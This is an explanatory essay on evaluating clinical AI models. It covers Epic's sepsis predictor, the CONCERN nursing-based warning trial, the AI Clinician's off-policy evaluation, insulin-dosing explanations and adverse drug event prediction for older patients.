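Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees instead of a weighted sum, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients before they switch it on. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

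| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before staff acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed for an alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before staff acted, when the alarm was right | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

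This time the external results match the developer's, and the AUROC hardly falls when only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture are counted. The second version also beat the first at every site, where the first version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

The alarms remain a burden on staff, who would assess four to eight flagged patients for each one who develops sepsis during the stay. If only sepsis within 12 hours of an alarm is counted, they would handle 21 to 35 alarms per case. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

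The appropriate alert threshold also differs between hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan catches as many cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its cases or raise far too many alarms. The model did better where more of the sepsis began outside the hospital, and worse in university hospitals with complicated patients. It also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis definition in that hour without a blood count, and at Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, performance largely followed how common sepsis was, and sepsis was more common in older patients.

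The label is a harder problem because it partly records staff behaviour. To count as a case, a patient needed failing organs plus a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody recognised or treated doesn't count as a missed case. An alarm may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which can make the alarm count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both points. They found that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch, which is reassuring about the second.

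The moment when a patient meets the label may also be too late a target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians, who read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met this type of definition. At Emory and MetroHealth, correct alarms came a median of 1.9 and 4.2 hours before that moment, later than these clinicians would have acted on average. However, survey participants who know that the subject is sepsis may suspect it sooner than a busy doctor would. It is still unknown whether the second version saves lives, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure that.

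### What CONCERN reads

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before routine vital signs show it, according to Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. A patient may look paler, take longer to recover after being turned in bed, or be slightly less alert than yesterday. A worried nurse checks on the patient more often and writes more in the record. But other staff rarely view these entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, and electronic records have no equivalent of the coloured sheet a nurse could put at the front of a paper chart.

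CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is designed to make this worry visible. Nurse researchers at Columbia University led its development. The model's inputs include the frequency and timing of observations, comments and notes, along with decisions about medication. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who was not part of the project, gives examples in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. A nurse might take more vital signs than usual, take them in the middle of the night when staff normally let patients sleep, or give more of the drugs prescribed for use as needed.

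CONCERN uses the fact that somebody measured a patient's blood pressure at 3 a.m. as a signal, even if the reading is a normal 120/80. A model that used only the value would not detect anything wrong. CONCERN also accounts for the time of day, the day of the week and how long the patient has been in hospital, since an extra measurement means less on the first day, when everyone gets many.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) describe the system and its trial in a preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. They developed the model, a set of boosted decision trees, on 217,166 hospital stays. It uses the last 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Deterioration means a cardiac arrest, an emergency call to a rapid response team, sepsis, a transfer to intensive care, or death.

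The system updates the score every hour and displays it as a green, yellow or red icon (low, increased or high risk) in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt their work, and they can double-click it to open a screen showing the factors behind the prediction.

### The randomised trial

The trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, covered 74 units in four hospitals from two health systems in the north-eastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to display the icon and 37 to continue as usual. Assigning whole units (a cluster-randomised design) makes sense because colleagues share information about their patients. Each health system took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022, and the analysis included 60,893 hospital stays.

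The table uses the preprint's figures and counts only each patient's first serious event. The hazard ratio compares how fast events occurred in the two groups, after adjustment for age, other illnesses, time in intensive care and other factors. A ratio of 0.64 means a 36% lower rate.

| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
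| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

According to Peter Liu's summary in the newsletter JournalFeed, the published article has the same ratios for death and transfers. The researchers found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions within 30 days.

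NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the published death rates that the system would prevent one death for every 250 patients. That may be slightly optimistic because, by chance, 12 of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the CONCERN units, and more patients die in intensive care. With the adjusted ratio of 0.64, the figure is nearer 300, which is still a large benefit from displaying a coloured icon.

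Patients in the CONCERN group also went home sooner, after an average of 6.6 days instead of 7.2. Rossetti and colleagues report this as an 11.2% difference, but the averages and the adjusted ratio of 0.914 both correspond to about 9%.

The trial left out many of the oldest and frailest patients. It excluded people in hospice or palliative care and those who had an order against resuscitation or intubation before any of the events. Such orders are common in advanced old age. Some patients who refuse resuscitation would still want treatment for an infection or a bleed, and the trial does not show whether CONCERN would help them.

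### More transfers to intensive care

The rise in unplanned transfers can be interpreted in several ways. Rossetti and colleagues regard it as part of the benefit because, in their view, staff recognised trouble earlier and moved patients to intensive care while treatment could still save them. A follow-up analysis summarised in Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* supports this. Among 54 patients who later developed sepsis and whose score had risen before an unplanned transfer, those transferred sooner after the rise were more likely to survive, and no one transferred more than 36 hours after the rise survived. But the group is very small, and patients transferred late may have differed in other ways, such as having an illness that was harder to recognise.

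A less favourable reading is that the icon led staff to transfer people who would have recovered on the ward. Gleason asks whether the rescue "was ever going to be needed". For a frail patient of 88, a needless stay in intensive care can cause confusion, weakness and new infections, as well as wasting money.

Another follow-up study examined 1,013 unplanned transfers. Patients from CONCERN units were less likely to die in hospital and had shorter stays than those from usual-care units. Columbia University takes this as a sign of better teamwork and earlier treatment. But needless transfers would produce the same result. If 30 of 100 transferred patients die, the death rate is 30%. If staff also transfer 25 people who would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 24% (30 of 125) without any lives being saved.

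The transfers could also have affected the main result because follow-up stopped at the first event. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, so more transfers would leave fewer deaths to count. A rough calculation from the hazard ratios gives about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers in the CONCERN group than usual care would have produced. The counting method could explain the fall in deaths only if nearly all the additional transferred patients had died, which is implausible, particularly since transferred patients from CONCERN units did better than the others. But the 36% applies only to deaths without an earlier sepsis, arrest or unplanned transfer, and many patients who die in hospital have one of these first.

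The supply of intensive care beds may also matter. Liu would want hospitals to add capacity before they introduce such a system. The trial took place during the pandemic, and if beds were scarce, an additional patient from a CONCERN unit might have taken a bed that a patient from a usual-care unit needed. Some of the difference between the groups would then come from harm to the comparison group, and the system would look better than it was.

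Needless transfers and earlier rescues can occur together, and the trial's totals don't show how many of each there were. But needless transfers save no lives, so it is hard to attribute the large fall in deaths to them.

### Why staff behaviour spoiled one system and served the other

Both models infer a patient's state from what the staff do, so, like the X-ray models that recognised the hospital, they could score well without detecting any disease. They differ mainly in who already has the information and who receives it. Epic's first model used doctors' orders and alerted the people who had written them or were carrying them out. CONCERN uses what nurses do and displays the result to the whole team, including doctors who seldom open the nurses' entries. A red icon gives the doctor new information even if it gives the nurse none, and the nurse can use it to support a request for the doctor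 to come.

When the behaviour occurs matters as much. A sepsis alarm is supposed to prompt an antibiotic order, so a model that relies on the order to detect sepsis is always late. An additional blood pressure reading comes before the decision to treat. In the invented case, CONCERN could have responded to any visits the nurse made in the hours before 2 p.m.

The distinction is imperfect, because a doctor who is already worried may ask for hourly vital signs, and CONCERN's warning would then reflect the doctor's own suspicion. Gleason notes that relatives, nursing assistants and physicians can all prompt the additional documentation. Rossetti and colleagues say the system predicts deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems, but this does not compare it with doctors. Kamran and colleagues' test, which counts only predictions made before the first medical order, would show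 how much of the warning is new to doctors. The trial is a good substitute for that test, because a system that provided no new information would be unlikely to reduce deaths.

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration*, found that models used both clinical values and signals of nurses' behaviour. They think combining the two may improve prediction.

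Clinicians' trust would have been a poor guide to which system worked. In interviews with 17 clinicians, summarised by Columbia University, trust in such models depended partly on whether the prediction agreed with the clinician's own impression. A sepsis model that repeats a doctor's suspicion would almost inevitably agree with that impression and so earn trust, but it would be of no use because it tells the doctor nothing new.

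The trial also doesn't show what CONCERN's explanations contributed. Rossetti and colleagues think displaying the factors behind a score may help nurses and doctors agree. But every CONCERN unit had both the icon and the screen of factors, so the benefit could have come entirely from the icon's colour. To find out, a trial would have to give some units the icon alone.

### Decline after deployment

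A model can get worse after a hospital installs it, because the patients, the staff's habits or the software change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news outlet STAT in which a sepsis algorithm lost much of its predictive value as the covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. The number of alarms matters as well as the AUROC, and ward staff would notice it long before anyone recalculated the AUROC. According to earlier work that Kamran and colleagues cite, Epic's first model ranked patients with and without covid-19 about equally well but raised alarms at very different rates in the two groups.

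One weakness of CONCERN is that it depends on charting habits, which, Gleason points out, vary between hospitals, between units and between nurses on the same unit. On hectic shifts, which tend to be those with the sickest patients, a nurse may take all the vital signs on time but enter them hours later. Nurses who know what data the model uses may also chart more to turn an icon red. Gleason doesn't see this as a flaw, because it gives nurses an effective way to express worry, but it changes what the score means. Monitors that record vital signs automatically every few minutes would be a bigger problem, because every patient's chart would be equally full, whether or not a nurse was worried.

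Some evidence suggests that the approach works elsewhere. Columbia University cites an independent test of the modelling method on data from 208 American hospitals, and a study at a rural hospital in which the score agreed with expert chart reviews for 97% of 265 patients. These results concern prediction, and nobody has yet repeated the trial to see whether deaths fall in other hospitals too.

Monitoring is difficult because a model's AUROC can fall when staff save the patients it flags, as van Amsterdam and colleagues showed. The share of patients with red icons who die also falls. If 20 of 100 such patients would die without help and staff save seven, the share drops from 20% to 13%. With sepsis, the distortion can instead make the model look better than it is, because an alarm can prompt staff to give antibiotics, which then count towards the sepsis label used to check the alarm.

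Wong and colleagues say that there is no standard solution. They would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model without showing staff the scores, but the hospitals relied on the alarms for patient care. A hospital can still record whether each alarm came before or after the first related order. Epic's first model would have failed this test from the start. Hospitals do not always act on poor results. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, a year and a half after Kamran and colleagues published their findings.

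### The comparison with drugs

CONCERN's trial gives some support to the view that a model should be judged more by its tested effects than by whether it can be explained. The philosopher Alex John London argues for this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still uncertain. They were right to use these drugs because experience and trials showed that patients benefited. Medicine also has a long record of treatments that had a convincing rationale but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining how.

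Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient, partly because people who look at a heatmap tend to assume that the model relied on what they would have looked for. They recommend thorough internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. They still think explanations can help developers look for faults in a model as a whole. Rudin, who wants readable models for important decisions, would agree with their criticism of post hoc explanations but would not accept an unreadable model.

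The comparison with drugs is an argument against using most models until someone has tested them in a trial. A company could not sell a new drug with only an AUROC as evidence, yet hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first model before researchers showed how little warning it gave. Rossetti and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found only 41 randomised trials of machine learning in all of health care.

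Even a good trial's results transfer less well between hospitals for software than for a drug, which contains the same molecule everywhere. Wong and colleagues studied one product, but each of the four health systems had adjusted it to its own patients, so the study in effect tested four models. A manufacturer can also change a model quickly. And a model affects patients only through the staff, who may be too few to respond to a red icon or may have stopped looking at it.

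A trial also gives an average, and small groups may fare differently. In CONCERN's trial, the reduction in deaths was greater among patients whose main language was not English (a hazard ratio of 0.42), according to Columbia University. Even 60,893 stays may be too few to measure the effect in the very old. Suppose 3% of the patients were over 90, divided equally between the groups, and 26 died under usual care and 17 with CONCERN. The ratio would be about 0.65, much like the overall result, but the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.35 to 1.2, so the system might have prevented most of the deaths in this group or caused additional ones.

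Defenders of the comparison can answer that drug trials also leave out many frail old people, and doctors prescribe the drugs to them anyway. On this view, the remedy for a gap in the evidence is to run trials in other places, report results for each age group, and keep monitoring afterwards. An explanation of a single prediction would not show how people over 90 fare, and the Michigan trial gives little reason to expect that such an explanation would protect them from a faulty model.

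But knowing how a treatment works does help doctors treat patients unlike those in the trials. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug can lower the dose for a woman of 88 with failing kidneys. The equivalent for a warning system is knowing what data it uses and when those data enter the record. This is much less than a full account of the calculation, but it would have been enough to raise doubts about Epic's first model before any hospital switched it on. It also gives a hospital that uses CONCERN a reason to test the system again when it buys monitors that chart automatically, which the hazard ratio alone would not.

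## Models that recommend drugs and doses

A red CONCERN icon warns staff that a patient may be getting worse but leaves them to choose the treatment. Models that recommend a drug and a dose are harder to test. Researchers can compare a diagnostic model's answer with the diagnosis in the record, but for a recommended treatment, the record shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. If doctors gave a woman with sepsis two litres of fluid and she died, nobody can look up whether she would have lived on the model's recommendation of half a litre and a drug to raise her blood pressure.

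The pneumonia records had a similar gap, since they lacked the death rate of asthmatics sent home. For a prescribing model, the records lack the outcome of the recommended treatment for every patient whose doctors chose something else. These patients matter most, because a model can change treatment only where its recommendation differs from the doctors' choice.

Researchers call a rule for choosing treatments a policy. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how patients would fare under one policy using the records of patients treated under another.

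### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. When sepsis lowers a patient's blood pressure, intensive care doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can harm the organs, and doctors differ widely in how much they give and when they start vasopressors.

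The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program looks for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. It never treated anyone. Komorowski and colleagues built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care stays at one Boston hospital, where the patients' average age was 64. They reduced these records to four elements:

- States: every four hours, a patient's 48 measurements and other data place him or her in one of 750 groups of similar patients. Discharge and death are two further states.
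- Actions: each of the two treatments has five dose levels, from none to high, which makes 25 combinations.
- Transitions: for each state and combination, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each other state. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
- Reward: a patient who is alive after 90 days earns 100 points and one who has died earns −100. Nothing that happens in between counts.

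The program then calculates the value of each action *a* in each state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*′) + 0.99 *V*(*s*′)]

*T* is the probability of moving to the next state *s*′, *R* is any reward on arrival and *V* is the expected reward from then on. In a made-up example, a vasopressor moves 70% of patients to a state worth 60 points and 30% to one worth −20. The vasopressor's value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20), or about 36. If extra fluid moves half the patients to each state, its value is about 20, so the program picks the vasopressor. That choice changes the value of every state that leads to this one, so the program recalculates and chooses again until no choice changes. It then has a table with one recommended combination for each state.

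This table is based on less data than it seems to be. Training used four fifths of the stays, at about 14 steps each, or roughly 200,000 steps in total. That averages about ten steps for each of the 18,750 pairs of state and action, and far fewer for doses that doctors seldom use.

On average, the finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on records of 79,073 stays in 128 other intensive care units. Patients there had received vasopressors 17% of the time, whereas the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The researchers estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 points and that of the policy at 84.5.

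Survival earns 100 points and death −100, so a score of 84.5 implies a death rate below 8%, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Halving the deaths by changing the doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce deaths from sepsis had failed.

### Six patients in a thousand

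The estimate of 84.5 comes from a method called importance sampling, which relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the model would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain it in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a paper that appeared shortly before the AI Clinician and shares three of its authors. The basic estimate of a policy's value is

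*V* = (1/*N*) Σ *w*ₙ*R*ₙ, with *w*ₙ = (*m*₁/*d*₁) × (*m*₂/*d*₂) × (*m*₃/*d*₃) × …

*N* is the number of patients, *R*ₙ is the reward for patient *n*, and *w*ₙ is the patient's weight. At each step, *d* is the probability that doctors would choose the dose the patient got, and *m* is the probability that the model would choose it. If the model recommends only one dose at each step, *m* is either 1 or 0. A single mismatch then makes the whole product zero, which removes the patient from the estimate.

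If doctors match the model's dose with probability 0.6 at each of ten steps, the chance that they match it throughout is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. About 6 of 1,000 patients therefore count toward the estimate, and each represents about 165 patients. If nine patients happen to match instead of six, and all nine survive, the estimated score is about 149, even though a policy under which nobody died would score 100.

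Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100 but introduces some bias, and it doesn't add patients. If all six survive, the estimate is 100, but a single death lowers it to 67, a larger change than the reported gap between the AI Clinician and the doctors.

The test set had 79,073 patients, so at the same rate about 480 of them would count. But the real rate was probably lower. Doctors gave a vasopressor dose very close to the recommended one 58% of the time and a very close fluid dose 36% of the time. If both doses matched in 36% of steps, the most these figures allow, and every step had the same chance of matching, about three patients in the test set would match for ten steps in a row. The estimate used broader dose bands, which are easier to match. The chances are also uneven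 in practice, because a stable patient who needs neither drug can match repeatedly.

To avoid discarding so many patients, Komorowski and colleagues let the policy choose some other combination 1% of the time, so that no weight is exactly zero, but this helps only a little. If the 1% is divided evenly among the alternatives, a patient who once got a different combination, which doctors choose for 10% of patients in that state, counts about 1/400 as much as one who matched throughout.

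Gottesman and colleagues tried four versions of importance sampling on a policy of the same kind, with 750 states, 25 actions and patients from the same Boston database. The estimates from the unweighted versions were spread over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. One of the two weighted versions made the learned policy look better than the doctors, but it used a model of the patients to reduce noise, and that model's overestimates carried over into the result. The learned policy showed no advantage under the other weighted version.

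Their policy also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program rated minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, above aggressive treatment. In another experiment, the program could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had identified patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment available to it. It no longer overused ventilation when it had more treatments to choose from.

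Grouping patients into states introduces another source of chance. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point. On average, the policies learned from the later groupings agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices. D'Amour and colleagues had found that equally good image models could fail in different ways, but here the randomness changes the dose a patient would get.

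### The policy of giving nothing

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues had estimated the value of a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. Since withholding both treatments from everyone with sepsis would kill people, they concluded that the model or the evaluation method was flawed.

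They blamed importance sampling. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have treated the patient differently. A policy can therefore improve its score by differing from the doctors in the hard cases.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimate for the zero-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients, because it discards anyone who received a drug. But they denied that their own policy benefits in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

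This answers only the extreme version of the objection. In theory, importance sampling corrects for severity by giving an enormous weight to the rare very sick patient who went untreated. The correction fails when there are no such patients. As reassurance, Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action. That may be enough to show that the advice is not bizarre, but importance sampling needs far more agreement. Even if clinicians had a 30% chance of matching the recommendation at each step, only about six patients in a million would still match after ten steps.

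They also simulated 2.5 million patients with their model, and 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the real data. The agreement is impressive, but the simulated patients received the doctors' treatment. It therefore supports the model's accuracy under that treatment and provides little evidence about what would have happened under other doses.

Another objection is that the four-hour steps can hide why a drug was given. A patient's blood pressure may collapse at one o'clock, and a vasopressor may restore it by two. The summary for noon to four can then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the program could learn that vasopressors suit patients with normal pressure. The first Epic sepsis model had a related fault, since its score also depended on when an order entered the record. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and call it an initial compromise with the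 available data.

Their argument is stronger on other points. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the program for keeping blood pressure up, but trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and treatments that improve such short-term measures can shorten lives. Jeter and colleagues also presented a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while the program recommended no treatment. However, they had reconstructed the program themselves, using one-hour steps and a different selection of patients, and a single case is weak evidence about the original.

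The dispute also covered interpretability. Komorowski and colleagues had trained random forests to predict whether the policy would give each drug, then ranked the patient data by importance to find out what the policy relied on. The ranking looked medically sensible, and they called the policy's decisions clinically interpretable. Jeter and colleagues responded with an imaginary policy that copies doctors except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses, who would often be old. Such a ranking would show those illnesses as important, and most doctors would find that reasonable. But the ranking does not show whether an illness makes treatment more or less likely, so it would look much the same if the policy gave these patients extra care.

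In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues defend the ranking as a description of the policy in general but agree that it doesn't explain an individual patient's dose. Gottesman and colleagues propose a more modest use of interpretability. They suggest asking clinicians whether the description of a patient's state leaves out anything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, an omission that no statistical test can rule out.

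### Doctors who adjusted the advice

Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective trials. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians' acceptance of AI treatment advice, was based on the AI Clinician and cited an estimate that models of this kind could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. But Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues wrote in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) that evaluations of such systems have either studied the output in isolation or measured how often clinicians accept it, regardless of its quality. Neither kind of evaluation can show whether patients live longer when clinicians use these systems.

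Sivaraman and colleagues examined a different sepsis model, which compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends one of 12 treatment plans. Weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients gave the model an advantage of 2.97 points over the doctors (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal values in several organ systems, a group that includes many older people in intensive care. For these patients, the estimate was 2.98 points in the doctors' favour. The interval for that estimate includes zero, but the drop compared with other patients was too large to be chance.

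The researchers then gave each of 228 American critical care physicians up to six complicated cases, one of which came without advice. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| | Share of decisions rated optimal |
|---|---|
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| Shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Shown options to avoid | 42.9% |
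| Always following the single recommendation | 31.8% |

The physicians did far better than the recommendation they were shown. When it was poor, they often seem to have chosen a neighbouring plan, such as the same fluid with a little more vasopressor. Neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than more distant ones. Some physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. But the group's advantage over physicians without advice could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077), and its members chose the exact recommendation more often than unaided physicians would have, whether it was good or poor.

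In the Michigan trial, by contrast, biased scores lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Clinicians can partly accept a recommended dose, which is harder with a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the participants in this experiment were specialists. The score in this experiment is the opinion of five experts, who also can't know how the patients would have fared under the other plans.

### Insulin doses with real and shuffled explanations

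Insulin doses are easier to evaluate than sepsis treatment because a blood glucose reading shows within hours whether a dose was too high or too low. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. A hospital in Shanghai has used it with explanations since December 2022. Clinicians who click on a recommended dose can see the ten factors, or pairs of factors, that contributed most to it, such as yesterday's glucose combined with yesterday's insulin.

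The first explanations often looked wrong to doctors. In one case, staff had halved a patient's lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3, and the glucose level after lunch rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, although medically it should raise it. To rule out such results, He and colleagues added constraints to the explanation method, and the new version showed the combination raising the dose. Experts judged 74.3% of the new explanation items fully correct, up from 52.5%.

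However, the constraints changed only the explanation, not the network that calculates the dose. If the network did lower the dose after a rise in glucose, the first explanation exposed a dangerous fault and the second concealed it. If the first explanation was a poor approximation of the network, the constraints may have improved it. The experts' ratings can't show which is true, because they measure how plausible an explanation is, not how faithfully it describes the network.

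Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the explanation as well. At least a week separated the rounds. The error is the average distance between their doses and those set by three specialists.

| | Alone | With dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

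Showing the clinicians the dose reduced their error by 0.13 units, and adding the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12. Neither reduction was statistically significant alone, but the combined reduction was. The explanation always came last, when the clinicians were seeing the cases for the third time. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the dose by itself contributed little to accuracy and that explanations may be indispensable. Most of the gain in accuracy came from junior clinicians, while senior clinicians mainly became more confident.

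In ten further cases, the researchers kept the network's recommended dose but replaced the explanation with a false one without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their contributions, and experts checked that none of the resulting items made medical sense. With the shuffled explanations, assistance helped less and in some cases did harm, especially among the junior clinicians.

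The clinicians therefore did not simply ignore the explanations, but it is less clear how they used them, because He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. A clinician who became suspicious of a nonsensical explanation and kept a sensible dose would lose points for being less confident, although a careful clinician should react this way. The score would also drop if the clinician changed a good dose because of the explanation.

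The experiment also pairs an absurd explanation with an ordinary dose. A wrong dose with a sensible explanation would be more dangerous and harder to catch, and constraints that make every explanation agree with medical knowledge could produce that combination. To test it, researchers would have to change the dose and keep the explanation plausible.

### Older patients on many drugs

Sepsis and insulin models adjust one or two treatments, but a woman of 85 may take a dozen drugs for five illnesses, and the most useful advice may be to stop one. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The future of multimorbidity management in the older adults*, describe AI as a "digital pharmacist" that can identify drugs with more risk than benefit and simulate the effect of withdrawing them. Her record doesn't show what would happen if she stopped a drug she still takes, so a model would have to learn this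 from people who did stop. Doctors often stop drugs because a patient has had a bad reaction or is dying, so those patients' outcomes may not predict hers.

Most models do something simpler than recommend a drug or dose. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Adverse Drug Events in Older Adults*, predicted which patients medication would harm within 90 days. They used the records of 7,505 outpatients aged 65 or over at one South Korean hospital, 366 of whom were harmed in that period. Although the study is about people on many drugs, 39% of the patients took fewer than five.

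Kim and colleagues tested the models on a fifth of the patients, about 1,500 people, among whom 73 events occurred. The patient numbers in this table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.704 | 0.705 |
| Events among flagged patients | 34 of 73 | 43 of 73 |
| Patients flagged | about 280 | about 450 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 12% | 10% |

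The readable model ranked patients as well as the random forest did, as Rudin would expect for structured data. Kim and colleagues still prefer the random forest overall, partly for its accuracy of 81%, but a rule that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 95%.

The predicted risks are also much too high. Both models flag patients whose predicted risk is 50% or more, yet only 12% of those flagged by the random forest had an event. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the calibration as acceptable. A doctor who saw a predicted risk of 60% might stop a drug when the true risk did not justify it.

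Counting each patient's drugs does fairly well compared with the random forest. Of the 855 patients on ten or more drugs, 12.5% had an event, about the same share as among those the random forest flagged. But the random forest flagged more people at that rate, so it found more of the events.

Kim and colleagues explained the random forest with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. The number of drugs contributed most to the predictions, followed by low sodium, diabetes and the burden of other illnesses. Such a list can help a clinic decide whose medication a pharmacist should review first, as Kim and colleagues propose.

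A pharmacist can't use the model to choose which drug to stop, because its inputs include how many drugs a patient takes but not which ones. In the logistic regression, each additional drug multiplies the odds of an event by 1.095. For a patient on ten drugs with a predicted risk of 12.5%, stopping any one of them lowers that risk to about 11.5%, whether it is a sleeping pill that makes her unsteady or a blood thinner that protects her from a stroke.

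Even that one-point drop does not predict the effect of stopping a drug, because people take many drugs when they are ill, and part of the risk that the model attributes to the number of drugs may come from illnesses that its other features describe poorly. Low sodium is also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may reflect frailty, chronic illness or an effect of the medication, and only the last would be a reason to change a prescription.

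Another problem is that the label counts harm from drugs but not harm from going without them, so a stroke after someone stops a blood thinner would not normally be an adverse drug event. If doctors used this model to choose treatments, the best policy by its measure would be to prescribe nothing. The AI Clinician's evaluation also favoured a zero-drug policy, though for a different reason.

### Renewals without a doctor

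All the models described so far leave the final decision to a clinician. Utah's 2026 pilot uses AI to renew prescriptions for drugs that a doctor has already chosen. The record shows how the patient has fared on the drug, but not how she would fare without it or on a lower dose. A dose that suited her at 75 may be too high at 85, when her kidneys clear the drug more slowly, and the reason for prescribing it may no longer apply.

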